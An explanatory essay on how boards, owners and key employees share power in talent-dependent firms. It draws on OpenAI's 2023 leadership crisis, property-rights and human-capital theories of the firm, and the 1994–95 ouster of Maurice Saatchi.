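# Ownership and the power of key staff in firms that depend on talent

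## What a board controls by law and what it cannot own

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Three days later, more than 700 of the company's roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors reinstated him and resigned (Confino, *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, 2023). Within days the board gave in and Altman returned.

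Owners and boards hold formal control, which is the legal right to decide what a company does and what happens to its property. But a law firm, an advertising agency or a research lab earns its income from its people's knowledge and contacts, and those people can leave. How much power the board keeps when they threaten to leave depends partly on law, which is the simpler part, and partly on economics.

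### Three kinds of board

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect directors and directors choose executives. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs OpenAI among many other American companies, the board manages the business or directs the people who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Officers such as the chief executive serve on terms that the bylaws or the board set. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove any director, with or without a reason. (One exception is a board whose directors serve staggered terms, where shareholders normally need a cause.)

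Shareholders cannot normally bypass the board. According to the law firm Hodgson Russ, the Delaware court in *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015) held that removing an officer is a business decision, which belongs to the directors unless the charter gives it to shareholders. A majority shareholder who wants a different chief executive may therefore have to change the board first.

The same board has final authority over the company's property. It can sell the building, license the patents, spend the cash, rename the product, or decide which project gets the computers and who may see the code. In practice it delegates most of this to executives, but it can take the decisions back.

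When a nonprofit controls a company, no shareholders can vote out the nonprofit's directors. OpenAI was in this position in 2023. Microsoft had put $13 billion into the business without getting a board seat, and Confino relays a report that Microsoft's chief executive heard of the dismissal one minute before the public did. Oversight of a nonprofit's directors falls instead to a public official. In *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, the nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui explained that a state attorney general can remove directors who disregard the organisation's purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". This supervision is distant, and day to day the directors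 answer to nobody.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 set out its nonprofit's powers in more detail. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. It held only 26% of the shares when the deal closed. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI also requires the company to get the nonprofit's written approval before it sells material assets or amends its stated mission. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, and on safety and security questions the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.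 The OpenAI Foundation still described itself as in control when it announced that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was joining its board in 2026.

So a party with about a quarter of the shares appoints the whole board. Oliver Hart (1989), in *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm*, distinguishes ownership as control over assets from ownership as a claim on profits. The two often go together, but they need not, and who can decide things depends on control.

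The California memorandum requires the company to provide the nonprofit, free of charge, with the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including research, intellectual property, AI models and "employees of the PBC" (the operating company). Listing employees is odd in light of the events of 2023. The company can assign staff to help its parent only while they work for it, a limit that does not apply to the models.

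In a partnership, a form many law firms have taken, the owners and the senior workers are largely the same people. Delaware's default rules, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, give each partner an equal say in management. A majority decides ordinary business, but every partner must consent to anything outside it and to the admission of a new partner. Partners may use the firm's property only on the firm's behalf. They can also hand management to a committee, which then looks much like a board.

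Expelling a partner is harder than dismissing an executive. Under the Delaware Code's *Delaware Revised Uniform Partnership Act*, the other partners can expel someone on grounds in their own agreement, by unanimous vote in a couple of narrow situations, or by going to court over, for instance, serious misconduct. But a partner has the power to leave at any time, "rightfully or wrongfully", and a partnership agreement may not vary that power. A partner who leaves wrongfully, such as before the end of an agreed term, owes damages for the harm, but the firm cannot make the partner stay.

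### Why a court will not make anyone stay

Employees are just as free to end their employment, usually at a lower cost. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, either side may end a job that has no fixed term by giving notice (section 2922 in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*). The section of Delaware's corporate law on choosing officers also allows any officer to resign in writing at any time.

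If an employee promises to stay for three years and leaves after one, the employer can sue for damages but cannot get an order for specific performance, which would compel the employee to do the work. The Restatement of Contracts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, states: "A promise to render personal service will not be specifically enforced." Section 3390 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* has the same rule and also bars courts from ordering employers to keep people on. In Britain, section 236 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* forbids any court to compel an employee to do any work or to attend the place of work.

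Telman (2025), in *When Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts Is the Right Remedy*, quotes a California appeal court's reasons for not ordering people to perform personal service contracts. A judge would have to assess how well the person was working, and courts are badly placed to supervise work that calls for special skill. The order would also violate the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude. It would force people back into a relationship that had already failed, often one that needs mutual confidence.

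Some scholars think the rule is too strict. Kimberly Krawiec and Nathan Oman, to whom Telman is replying, would let courts order performance in a few cases, such as those of a sports coach, a specialised teacher or a pop star. They consider the comparison with servitude obtuse when the person has plenty of bargaining power. They also argue that damages often fall short of the real loss, while an order to perform would lead both sides to negotiate a price for release. Telman accepts much of this but doubts that courts could make sure the work was done properly. People who have to work against their will may do it half-heartedly, and this would be hard to prove, since a coach can have a losing season even when trying.

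That worry seems to matter most for research and other creative work, because no change in the law would remove it. A court could in principle order a scientist to sit at a desk, but not to have a good idea. The proposed reform also would not cover employees without a fixed term, who break no promise by leaving, so it would be of little help to a board facing hundreds of resignations at once. Employers can use pay and contract terms to discourage employees from leaving, but employees can still choose to go.

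### Who owns a skill

Economists call the skill, knowledge and relationships that people carry with them and no one else can own human capital. A plumber's knack for finding a leak is human capital, but the van and wrenches are not. Becker (1962) gave the idea its standard treatment in *Investment in Human Capital*. He noted that a company needs a patent or secrecy to keep hold of an invention, while a person needs neither to keep hold of a skill, because "a skill cannot be used without permission of the person possessing it".

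Hart bases his theory of the firm on the same distinction. He identifies a firm with its nonhuman assets: machines, stock, buildings, cash, client lists, patents, copyrights, and whatever contracts pass to a new owner. Someone who buys a restaurant gets the lease, the ovens and the name, but the chef's ability still belongs to the chef.

The buyer does get residual control rights, the right to decide how an asset is used wherever no contract or law settles the matter. Suppose a delivery firm gives a driver a van under a contract that covers routes and hours but not weekends. If the driver wants to take the van home on Friday, the firm decides. Hart's example is a factory whose supply contract doesn't specify the speed of the production line or the number of shifts. No contract can foresee everything, so there are always gaps, and the asset's owner decides how to fill them. An employer can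 also fill gaps in an employee's duties, but only up to a point, because an employee, unlike an asset, can resign.

How much a resignation hurts a firm depends on the kind of skill the person has. Becker calls training general when it is useful in many firms. His examples are a machinist who learns the trade in the army and can then work in steel or aircraft, and a doctor who trains at one hospital and practises at another. Training is specific when it raises a person's output more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Knowing which colleague can fix a billing error, or how a company's twenty-year-old software fails, is firm-specific human capital, worth a lot in that company and almost nothing in others.

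From this Becker works out who pays for training. His result for the starting wage is

W = MP′ − (1 − a)C

where MP′ is what the trainee could have produced without stopping to train, C is the full cost of the training, and a is the share of the later gains that the employer keeps. Suppose a trainee could produce $4,000 a month and the training costs $1,000. If the skill is completely general, other firms will bid the worker's pay up by as much as the skill is worth, the employer keeps nothing (a = 0), and so the trainee bears the whole cost and starts on $3,000. If the skill is specific and the two sides share the gains equally, the wage is $3,500. Afterwards the employer pays a specifically trained worker more than anyone else would, but less than the worker brings in. Each now loses something if they part, and that makes parting less likely.

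Employers lose people when they pay for general training and then offer skilled staff less than other employers do. Becker's example is the American military, which largely paid for such training and lost skilled people to civilian employers who offered more. Well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

The remaining term, the outside option, is what a person or a company would have if the two parted. A tenant who has already found another flat can argue about the rent more forcefully than one with nowhere to go. Becker quotes a passage from the economist Alfred Marshall about a head clerk who knows one business thoroughly. Losing him might cost the firm several times his salary, but he probably could not earn half that salary anywhere else. Because the clerk and the firm both have poor outside options, there is a wide range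 of wages that both would accept rather than part. Marshall thought the outcome within that range was arbitrary in theory. Becker replied that Marshall had overlooked the effect of wages on whether people quit. Either way, the clerk's bargaining position is stronger if a rival firm can use his knowledge, and the employer's is stronger if it has a well-trained deputy.

### A strong claim and a weak one

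People who draw a lesson from OpenAI's reversal tend to conflate two claims. The stronger is that ownership means little where people are the key asset. On this view, the owners have the desks and servers, the staff have what makes the money, and the owners' rights last only as long as the staff tolerate them. Bethany McLean, co-host of Capitalisn't, concluded from the episode that the board was "toothless".

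The weaker claim is that ownership is one source of bargaining power among several. Hart explains why ownership gives power by asking why an employee heeds an employer's wishes more than a grocer heeds a customer's. The customer can only take his business elsewhere, and the grocer will find another customer, but the employer can take away the assets the employee works with and give them to someone else. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) adds another source of power, access to critical resources, meaning things or people that a company needs and cannot soon replace. It argues that controlling this access can serve some of the purposes of ownership better than ownership does.

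Which view is right depends on how badly the people need the property. A lawyer with loyal clients may need little more than a phone and a room, while a scientist whose experiments take a warehouse of computers needs somebody who owns one. If departing staff can quickly buy, rent or rebuild the property they used, the leverage Hart describes is weak and the strong claim comes close to the truth. Otherwise the strong claim fails, however talented the staff are.

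If the strong claim is right, people who change employers should do about as well as before, and companies that lose their best people should soon decline, whatever else they own. Staff should also capture most of the profit and win nearly every serious fight with a board. If only the weak claim is right, people who move should perform somewhat worse without the old firm and its property, and some companies should lose famous staff without declining. The winner of a dispute should depend on job offers, contracts, unpaid shares and how easily replacements can be found.

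The OpenAI case alone cannot decide between the strong claim and the weak one. Microsoft's chief executive had publicly offered a job to anyone who left, which gave the staff an excellent outside option. Microsoft also supplied the computing power on which OpenAI ran, and Confino considered the possibility of withholding it the investor's trump card. The case can therefore be read as employees overruling a board, as the strong claim holds, or as employees succeeding with the support of a wealthy owner of computers, as the weak claim holds. Successful walk-outs are also more likely to make headlines than cases in which employees dislike a decision but stay because leaving would cost too much. A fair test has to include cases in which a board dismissed somebody important and the company carried on.

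## How owning assets gives power over people

Economists took decades to explain how ownership gives power over staff. In 1937 Ronald Coase described the firm as a place where a boss gives orders. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz objected in 1972 that a boss has no special means of enforcing those orders, because an employee who refuses will probably at worst lose the job. They compared the boss to a grocer's customer, who can stop buying from the grocer.

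Hart's reply, that an employer also controls the assets, comes from the property-rights theory of the firm. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) develops the theory for two companies with one manager each. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extends it to any number of workers and assets.

### From gaps in contracts to the power to exclude

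The theory concerns the value of an asset owner's right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart imagine a publisher who wants a second print run that the contract with the printer doesn't cover. The two can still make a deal, but a printer who owns the press will get better terms than one who works on the publisher's.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power company that builds a plant next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. The contract permits high-ash coal, low-ash coal costs the mine more to produce, and bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. The mine's owner can therefore demand a high price for switching, which economists call hold-up. A power company that expects this might build halfway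 between several mines and accept higher transport costs, or it might buy the mine before building. As the owner, it can order the mine's manager to dig low-ash coal and replace her if she refuses.

If nobody else can run the mine, though, the manager can ask for an enormous raise before she carries out the order, so the power company gains very little from buying the mine. Hart thinks the theory applies to most businesses because most managers are at least somewhat replaceable. Grossman and Hart had already noted that it barely applies to a law firm with a single lawyer, because a client who buys the firm may find it no easier than before to get a special service from the lawyer.

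Theorists have had trouble explaining why contracts have gaps. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that fully rational parties could include a procedure in their contract for testing each other's claims later, with fines for lying, and so would not need ownership. Hart knows of no real contract that does this. He concluded that people are not fully rational and changed his approach. To understand companies, it is probably enough to know that real contracts have gaps, whatever the reason.

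Hart and Moore define ownership only as the right to keep other people away from an asset. The owner of a building decides who may enter, and the owner of an insurance company's client list decides who may see it. An employer can use this right to dismiss one worker while keeping the machines and everybody else. A customer who dislikes the same worker can only stop dealing with the whole firm, and so loses the good workers and the machines as well.

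Hart illustrates the difference with Fisher Body, a car-body supplier that General Motors bought in 1926. Suppose General Motors wants more bodies than its contract with Fisher provides for. If Fisher is independent, its managers can withhold both the factory and their own work. Once General Motors owns the factory, they can withhold only their work, which is usually a much weaker threat. In a footnote, Hart adds that the two threats are equally strong if nobody can replace the managers, which he considers rare.

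An employee who expects to need a machine next year has a reason now to please whoever will control it then. Control over things therefore gives some indirect control over people, even though nobody can own another person's skills.

### Who should own what

The theory also predicts who will own an asset, because ownership affects how much people invest in learning to use it. In Hart and Moore's example, a yacht's chef can spend 100 on learning a new cuisine and then provide a service that a rich customer values at 240. No one else would pay for it, there are no other yachts nearby, and the parties cannot set the chef's reward in advance.

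If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the customer. An equal split of the 240 among the three gives the chef 80, which doesn't cover the cost of learning the cuisine, so he never learns it. If the customer owns the yacht, she and the chef can hire another skipper if necessary. The chef then splits the 240 with the customer alone and gets 120, which makes the effort worthwhile. He would also get 120 if he owned the yacht.

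Now suppose the skipper can also spend 100 studying the history of the islands, which would add another 240. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper won't invest, because a three-way split of the 240 leaves the skipper only 80. The chef and the skipper will both invest only if the customer owns the yacht. So the customer should own it even though he invests nothing, because nobody can profit from it without him.

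Hart and Moore derive several rules from this kind of reasoning. If only one person has an investment to make, that person should own everything. Anyone who is indispensable to an asset should own it. Assets that are useless apart, such as a lock and its key, should have one owner, while unrelated assets should have separate owners. If an asset is productive only when more than half of a group of skilled people work with it, the group should control it by majority vote. They suggest this may explain partnerships.

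By these rules, outsiders should seldom own a company that depends on a few irreplaceable people. Yet many outsiders do own such companies, and one likely reason is that the key people lack the money to buy them. Hart and Moore assume that everyone can afford whatever they ought to own, but a team of scientists may be unable to pay for its laboratory.

Grossman and Hart compared the theory with the American insurance industry, where the valuable asset is the list of policyholders. Some agents own their lists and can move customers to another insurer. Others sell for an insurer that keeps the list if they leave. An agent's care matters most where customers regularly decide whether to renew, so the theory predicts that agents will own the list in those kinds of insurance. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, but only about 12% in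 life insurance, where customers switch less. This pattern fits the theory, but it is only a comparison between kinds of insurance, and another economist had explained part of it by who pays for the advertising.

### How the two sides split the money

The theory also shows what an owner's rights are worth in a negotiation. Let V be what the owner and the staff can earn together. Let a be the owner's outside option, meaning what the assets would earn without these staff, and let b be the staff's outside option, what they could earn without these assets. (This a has nothing to do with the a in Becker's wage formula.) Grossman and Hart assume that each side gets as much as it would have without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds:

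owner's share = a + (V − a − b)/2

The staff get b plus the same half. The table applies this to three imaginary companies that each earn 100.

| | Owner's outside option (a) | Staff's outside option (b) | Owner gets | Staff get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 70 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Mixed company | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Firm of stars | 10 | 70 | 20 | 80 |

The factory's owner can hire other workers fairly soon, and the workers can do little without the machines. The firm of stars might be an advertising agency whose clients would leave with its creative team. The mixed company might make software that newcomers could learn to maintain, but slowly. The owner has the same legal title in all three. Staying together adds 20 in each case, and each side takes 10, so the results differ only because the outside options differ.

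The formula simplifies to (V + a − b)/2. If a rival raises its offer to the staff by one dollar, fifty cents move from the owner to the staff, even if nobody accepts the offer.

The value of ownership to the owner is the share they would lose by transferring it to the staff. In the factory, the transfer might reverse the outside options, leaving the former owner with 10 and the workers with 70. The former owner's share would then fall from 80 to 20, so ownership is worth 60. In the agency, the staff would gain a name and a lease. If that lowered the owner's outside option, a, from 10 to 0 and raised the staff's, b, from 70 to 80, the owner's share would fall only from 20 to 10.

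The outside options also depend on how many people would leave at once. Suppose a company earns 100 with all ten of its programmers, 94 with any nine and 10 with none, and each programmer could earn 4 elsewhere. If one threatens to leave while the rest stay, the company would lose only 6, and the formula gives that programmer 5. Ten separate bargains like this cost the owner 50. If the ten bargain as a group, the owner's outside option is 10 and theirs is 40, so the formula gives them 65 in total. An owner has an advantage over a customer because the owner can drop one person and keep the rest, but that advantage disappears when the rest would leave too.

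The even split is an assumption. For larger groups, Hart and Moore use a rule called the Shapley value, which gives each person the average of what their arrival would add to the business across all the orders in which people could join. With two parties, this gives the same answer as the formula. The factory owner adds 70 by arriving first and 90 by arriving second (100 less the 10 that the workers could make alone), and the average is 80.

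The theory's predictions can change radically if people bargain differently, as David de Meza and Ben Lockwood showed in 1998. Moore credits them in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, where he lists this among the theory's weaknesses. In the kind of bargaining they studied, an outside option matters only if it beats what the person would get by staying. Starting from an equal split of 100, the factory owner would get 70, the stars would get 70, and the two sides of the mixed company would get 50 each. Raising the outside option of the mixed company's staff from 30 to 45 would gain them nothing. The owner still does best in the factory and worst in the firm of stars, so the formula seems a better guide to who is stronger than to exact amounts.

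The same arithmetic may explain why companies that consist mainly of their staff find it hard to raise money. Hart describes a later model, also built with Moore, in which a manager borrows 100 for a project that will pay 120 and promises to repay the 100. Halfway through, she threatens to quit unless the lender reduces the debt. If the project is worth nothing without her and the two have equal bargaining power, the lender gets only 60 and should not have made the loan. If the lender could seize equipment worth 80, it would get 80 + (120 − 80)/2 = 100 and break even. AI labs can own a lot of property that keeps its value when people leave, which makes them easier to finance than the agency.

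A company can also move up the table as it ages. Hart cites research that found a start-up's business plan to be an important and lasting source of its value, and other research that found its people to be very important in the early stages. He also cites Raghuram Rajan, who suggests that a company matures partly by standardising its work until no individual matters that much. The owner's outside option then improves even though ownership has not changed.

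### When the board cannot take money

In the basic model, the parties always choose the decision with the highest total value, because they can bargain without cost and pay each other. Ownership affects how they share the proceeds, and therefore how much they invest beforehand. Dessein points out in *Incomplete Contracts and Firm Boundaries* (2012) that control rights in such models change only what each side can threaten, not the decision they reach.

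Suppose an owner would gain 30 by closing a research project, while keeping it open is worth 50 to the staff. In the model, the project stays open whoever has the right to decide. The staff pay nothing if they have that right, but if the owner has it, they must pay to keep the project open, perhaps by accepting lower wages. The price is 40 if the two sides split the gain of 20 evenly.

Bargaining over payment works badly for a mission board, whose legal duty is to a stated purpose. Its directors may not keep a payment for abandoning that purpose, and they may believe that no sum would make up for doing so. The closest case Hart discusses is a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, in which a manager gets satisfaction from pursuing her vision for the company. She cannot transfer that satisfaction to anyone, and she has too little money to buy an investor's consent, so the outcome depends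 on who has control. An investor who has it may choose a more profitable strategy even if the manager loses more satisfaction than the strategy adds in profit.

A board with formal control doesn't win every dispute with key staff, because its control doesn't extend to their labour. It has to judge whether its own purpose is better served by keeping its decision and losing the staff, or by giving way and keeping them.

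Suppose the trustees of an animal shelter dismiss the director, and all the keepers threaten to leave. If volunteers could take over by the weekend, the trustees can refuse to back down. If the animals would go hungry, giving in may serve the shelter's purpose better, even if the dismissal was justified. The keepers' threat is believable only if they would rather leave than work under a new director. Both sides' outside options still matter, but the trustees judge theirs by whether the animals would be fed. They have to judge this quickly and could easily be wrong, so they may give in to a threat the shelter could have survived or refuse one it could not.

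### Why companies own assets and employees mostly don't

Holmström (1999), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, objects that the theory, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. If the point of ownership is to give people reasons to invest, each asset should be assigned separately to whoever needs the encouragement. But real companies own practically everything they use in production, and employees bring only their human capital. Dessein similarly objects that the standard model contains just a buyer and a seller, with no management or head office.

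Holmström, in *Grossman-Hart (1986) as a Theory of Markets*, notes that under existing theory, assets that depend on each other should have a single owner, because otherwise each owner could hold up the rest. His own explanation is that whoever controls a set of assets can set the terms on which people may work with them. He compares the firm to an island economy, where owning the assets lets the chief executive set the "rules of the game" for everyone who chooses to do business there.

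Companies want this power because rewards that suit one person can harm the rest. Suppose a bank let each salesperson own a client list and keep the profit from it. They would all work hard for their own clients, but none would have much reason to train a junior or pass a client to a colleague who could serve that client better. If the bank owns the lists, it can weaken the individual rewards, base part of each bonus on the team's results and move clients between people. Separate owners would have to negotiate each change.

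On this account, owning assets lets a company organise work as well as influence how the profit is split. Holmström remarks that Marx would have recognised this picture of concentrated power, though Marx thought its main purpose was to exploit the workers. Holmström thinks its purpose is to organise work better where markets do it badly. In his view, the system works partly because workers own their human capital and can take it elsewhere, which keeps the company's power in check.

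His explanation is most convincing for a company whose assets people need to use together. Ownership gives less power in the advertising agency, where the team could rent another island within a week. His explanation also separates power from personal wealth, because the chief executive who sets the rules gets power from deciding who may work with the assets and need not own any of them.

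## How control of something irreplaceable gives power without ownership

The property-rights theory traces an owner's power to the right to keep people away from assets they need. It explains less when a company's assets are ordinary things that anyone can buy. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales wrote *Power in a Theory of the Firm* partly to fill this gap. They argue that the critical resource that gives power can be a person, an idea or a client's trust, as well as property.

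A company can buy a machine and own it immediately, but it has to build control over a client relationship gradually. In *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (2001), Rajan and Zingales describe how people become tied to a resource by adapting to it. Suppose an account manager has spent years learning how one designer thinks. He does excellent work with her and ordinary work with anybody else, so if she leaves, he has a good reason to follow. Her talent gives her some hold over his skill and the clients he looks after. The group of people who depend on her may not match the company's legal boundaries at all.

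### Why access can work better than ownership

A founder can use the same process deliberately by deciding who gets access to the resource, which is the chance to use it or work with it. For example, a talent agent might introduce her assistant to a film star. The introduction is worth nothing to the assistant unless he learns what the star wants and how to get it. If the agent instead gave him a share of the office building, he would collect rent however little he learned. Rajan and Zingales claim that the power access gives depends more closely on making the right investment than the power ownership gives, and this is one of the two advantages they see in access.

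They also argue that ownership can discourage people from specialising. The bargaining formula from the previous section shows how, using invented figures. A film editor owns an editing suite, and she and a studio can earn 100 together. She could earn 60 with the suite elsewhere, and the studio could earn 20 without her or the suite. Working together earns them 20 more than working apart, so she gets her 60 plus half of that 20, or 70.

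Suppose she could rebuild the suite around the studio's unusual format at no cost. Together they would earn 120, but other customers would have little use for the new set-up, so her outside option would fall to 20. Her share would be 20 + (120 − 20 − 20)/2 = 60. Specialising would raise the total by 20 but leave her 10 worse off, so she keeps the suite as it is.

If the studio owns the suite, it could earn 60 with another editor, and she could earn only 10 on her own. Her share is 25 if she doesn't adapt to the format and 35 if she does. She is poorer than she was as an owner, but adapting now pays. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) accept in *Theory of firm scope* that taking assets away from people sometimes gives them better reasons to invest in a relationship.

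This also suggests a use for an outside owner. If the editor and the studio both need to specialise, whichever of them owns the suite may hold back from specialising to keep it saleable. An outsider who neither edits nor makes films has no such choice to make. Under Hart and Moore's rules, an outsider should not own the suite, because they would take a share of the income and leave less to reward the people who invest. Rajan and Zingales's theory gives a reason why ownership by a third party, such as a nonprofit board, may be worthwhile despite this. That depends on which effect is larger, and the theory alone can't settle this for a particular company.

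### When a team can rebuild the assets

An owner's hold over staff also weakens when money is easy to raise. Rajan and Zingales argued in 2001 that deregulation, better accounting and more inventive lenders had made equipment and buildings easier to obtain elsewhere, especially for people who knew how to use them. Managers who once needed the parent company's cash could now leave, raise their own and buy the same things. Shareholders contributed to this in the 1980s, when they began making managers justify each new project to investors. A manager who can persuade a company's own shareholders can probably persuade other investors too.

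Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild Semiconductor to found Intel shortly after a scientist in Moore's department discovered a new way of making memory chips, which became an important part of Intel's plans. Rajan and Zingales also cite Amar Bhidé's finding that 71% of the firms on a list of young, fast-growing American companies had founders who copied or modified an idea from their previous job. The list includes only successful firms, so it doesn't show how often such departures fail.

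Rajan and Zingales (2000), in *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy*, examine what a founder can do about this, using the example of a watchmaker with a superior technique and two possible managers, Ram and Pietro. Each person can produce 1 with her technique. A manager who copies it can produce only 0.75, because he has not seen all of it. The town has room for one watchmaker, and whichever team produces more will drive out the other.

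An owner can lose her firm by letting someone else command an employee's loyalty. If her two managers deal only with her, neither is a threat, because a manager who leaves produces 0.75 by himself and can't compete with the 1 she produces by herself. But if Ram reports to Pietro and has learned to work only with him, Ram has to go when Pietro leaves. Together they produce 1.5 and put her out of business. Pietro keeps 1.125 after paying Ram, compared with 0.75 if he had stayed.

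Keeping the managers apart, though, means each earns only 0.5 a period, or 1 over a career of two periods. If learning the job properly costs 1.01, neither will learn it.

She can avoid this by hiring them one at a time, provided that the technique is a little harder to copy. Suppose a copy yields 0.49. In the first period she employs only Pietro. He cannot outcompete her, so he learns the job, expecting 0.5 now and 0.75 later, when he has a subordinate. In the second period she puts Ram under him. Pietro could now get 0.735 by leaving with Ram, but he gets 0.75 by staying, and he has already made the effort to learn to work with her. He stays, and his loyalty helps protect her against new recruits. Rajan and Zingales compare such employees to a Praetorian Guard.

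The founder has to be present at the start for this to work. An investor who stays at a distance cannot start the firm if newcomers could easily take the idea, because the first people hired would leave with it. Outside ownership becomes possible only after some employees have specialised. The model also predicts steep hierarchies with promotion by seniority where machinery matters most, and flat hierarchies where client relationships matter most, with a few juniors eventually buying a stake.

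Krishna Kumar, Rajan and Zingales compared industries in 15 European countries and found that firms in industries with few physical assets were relatively larger where the courts worked well. This fits the view that good courts make ideas and clients harder to steal, but countries with good courts also differ in many other ways.

The remedies in the 2001 paper are more ordinary. A company can sell everything under one brand, so that a team that leaves must start without a known brand of its own. It can innovate so fast that whatever the team takes is out of date before they have filled the gaps in their ranks. It can give staff shares that they lose if they leave. Rajan (2012), in his presidential address to the American Finance Association, added that an entrepreneur who wants outside money must at some point make everyone in the firm replaceable, including herself.

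The risk of breakaways is easy to overstate. Rajan and Zingales themselves note that intellectual property may have become better protected over the same period, and that consulting firms have grown around shared databases of past work, which a departing consultant can't take. Easy finance also helps a departing team only if the assets it needs are for sale. A well-funded team is still stuck if it needs equipment that nobody will supply for two years.

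### Who decides when the boss doesn't know

Staff can also have power without threatening to leave. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders often have little control over a board, the board may defer to the executives, and the executives may approve whatever the divisions propose.

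In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate must choose among projects that look alike until somebody studies them. With probability E the boss learns what the projects are worth, and with probability e the subordinate does. If the boss knows, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favourite and she accepts, because a project that suits him is usually at least tolerable for her, while one chosen blindly could be a disaster. If neither knows, they undertake no project.

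The subordinate gets his way when he is informed and the boss is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the boss is informed and e the probability that the subordinate is. Suppose the boss is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 80%. Her choice then prevails in 20% of cases and his in 64%, although she could have overruled him every time. The remaining 16% produce no project. Overload, urgent deadlines and divisions among superiors all make the subordinate more likely to get his way, and part-time directors often face all three.

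The boss can rely less on her subordinate by studying projects more closely herself, but this weakens his incentive to find good ones, because his effort benefits him only when she is uninformed. He may also withhold information from her. In one version of the model, he can give her information that makes her own investigation easier, but he withholds it if his chance of being informed exceeds the fraction of his benefit that he would still get from her favourite project. For example, he withholds it if that chance is 80% and the fraction is one half.

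To keep real authority over a research programme, a board would have to employ people who understand the research and accept some loss of initiative. Even so, the power that comes from knowing more than the boss is more fragile than a believable threat to leave. It lasts only while the boss remains ignorant, and it does not help an employee she has already decided to dismiss. The basic model leaves out resignation because every project the boss would choose is acceptable to both her and the employee.

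### When staff capture the profits

A company can be much better than its rivals and still earn only ordinary profits if its staff take the difference in pay. Coff (1999), in *When Competitive Advantage Doesn't Lead to Performance*, argues that companies whose advantage lies in knowledge are particularly at risk of this. Such an advantage lasts because rivals can't imitate it. The knowledge may be specific to one firm, spread across many working relationships, or so complex that nobody can say what causes the success. But an owner who doesn't know why a team does well will also have trouble replacing it. Coff argues that what creates the advantage therefore also helps predict who will get the money.

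If the knowledge is firm-specific, though, the staff also have poorer outside options, as Becker's analysis of training implies. To judge how much the staff can claim, one has to look at both sides of the bargain, and the theories so far suggest what to ask:

- How long would it take to replace these people, and what would the company lose in the meantime?
- What could they earn elsewhere, after the costs of leaving?
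- Would they leave together or one at a time?
- Do they know things about the work that the owners would need in order to overrule them?
- Does anyone stand between the company and something it needs? Blyler and Coff (2003), in *Dynamic capabilities, social capital, and rent appropriation*, argue that employees who connect separate groups, deal with outsiders or sit at the centre of a network can make the most credible claims, even when nobody can measure what they contribute.

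If most of the answers favour the staff, low profits are poor evidence that the company is doing badly, because salaries may include money that would otherwise be profit.

### Saatchi & Saatchi, 1994 to 1995

Zingales's *In Search of New Foundations* (2000) argued that existing theories of the firm were little help in understanding the new kind of company then emerging. He and Rajan used the advertising group Saatchi & Saatchi as their example of a company whose legal owners lacked power over it.

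The brothers Maurice and Charles Saatchi had founded the agency about 25 years earlier and greatly expanded it in the 1980s, partly by paying high prices for consulting firms and other businesses unrelated to advertising. The recession then left it with a massive debt. By late 1994 the shares had fallen 97% from their peak before the 1987 crash, according to The Independent's *Saatchi to be stripped of name*. That March, Maurice, the chairman, had won an open dispute with his chief executive, Charles Scott.

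The shareholders were less forgiving. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Co-Founder of Saatchi & Saatchi Ad Agency Scorns New Regime, Quits*, a minority group led by David Herro, a Chicago fund manager, had already forced Charles Saatchi off the board when it objected to a share-option deal for Maurice that could have been worth an estimated $7.5 million. The board removed Maurice on 16 December 1994, a date given in The Christian Science Monitor's *Sacked Saatchi Brothers May Start Own Ad Agency*, and he left the company altogether in the first week of January.

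He was a critical resource in Rajan and Zingales's sense. The Independent described him as an active senior contact for Mars, Procter & Gamble, British Airways and the tobacco company Gallaher. Marketing Week's *Zenith regains 5m from Mars* (1995) reported that the brothers who controlled Mars had written to the group threatening to withdraw their business if he left.

Three senior executives resigned within about a month of Maurice's removal: Jeremy Sinclair, the acting chairman and chief creative director; Bill Muirhead, who ran North America; and David Kershaw, the chairman of the UK business. They told The Independent that they were fed up with power politics by big shareholders. Maurice announced a rival agency in January, and senior defectors joined it.

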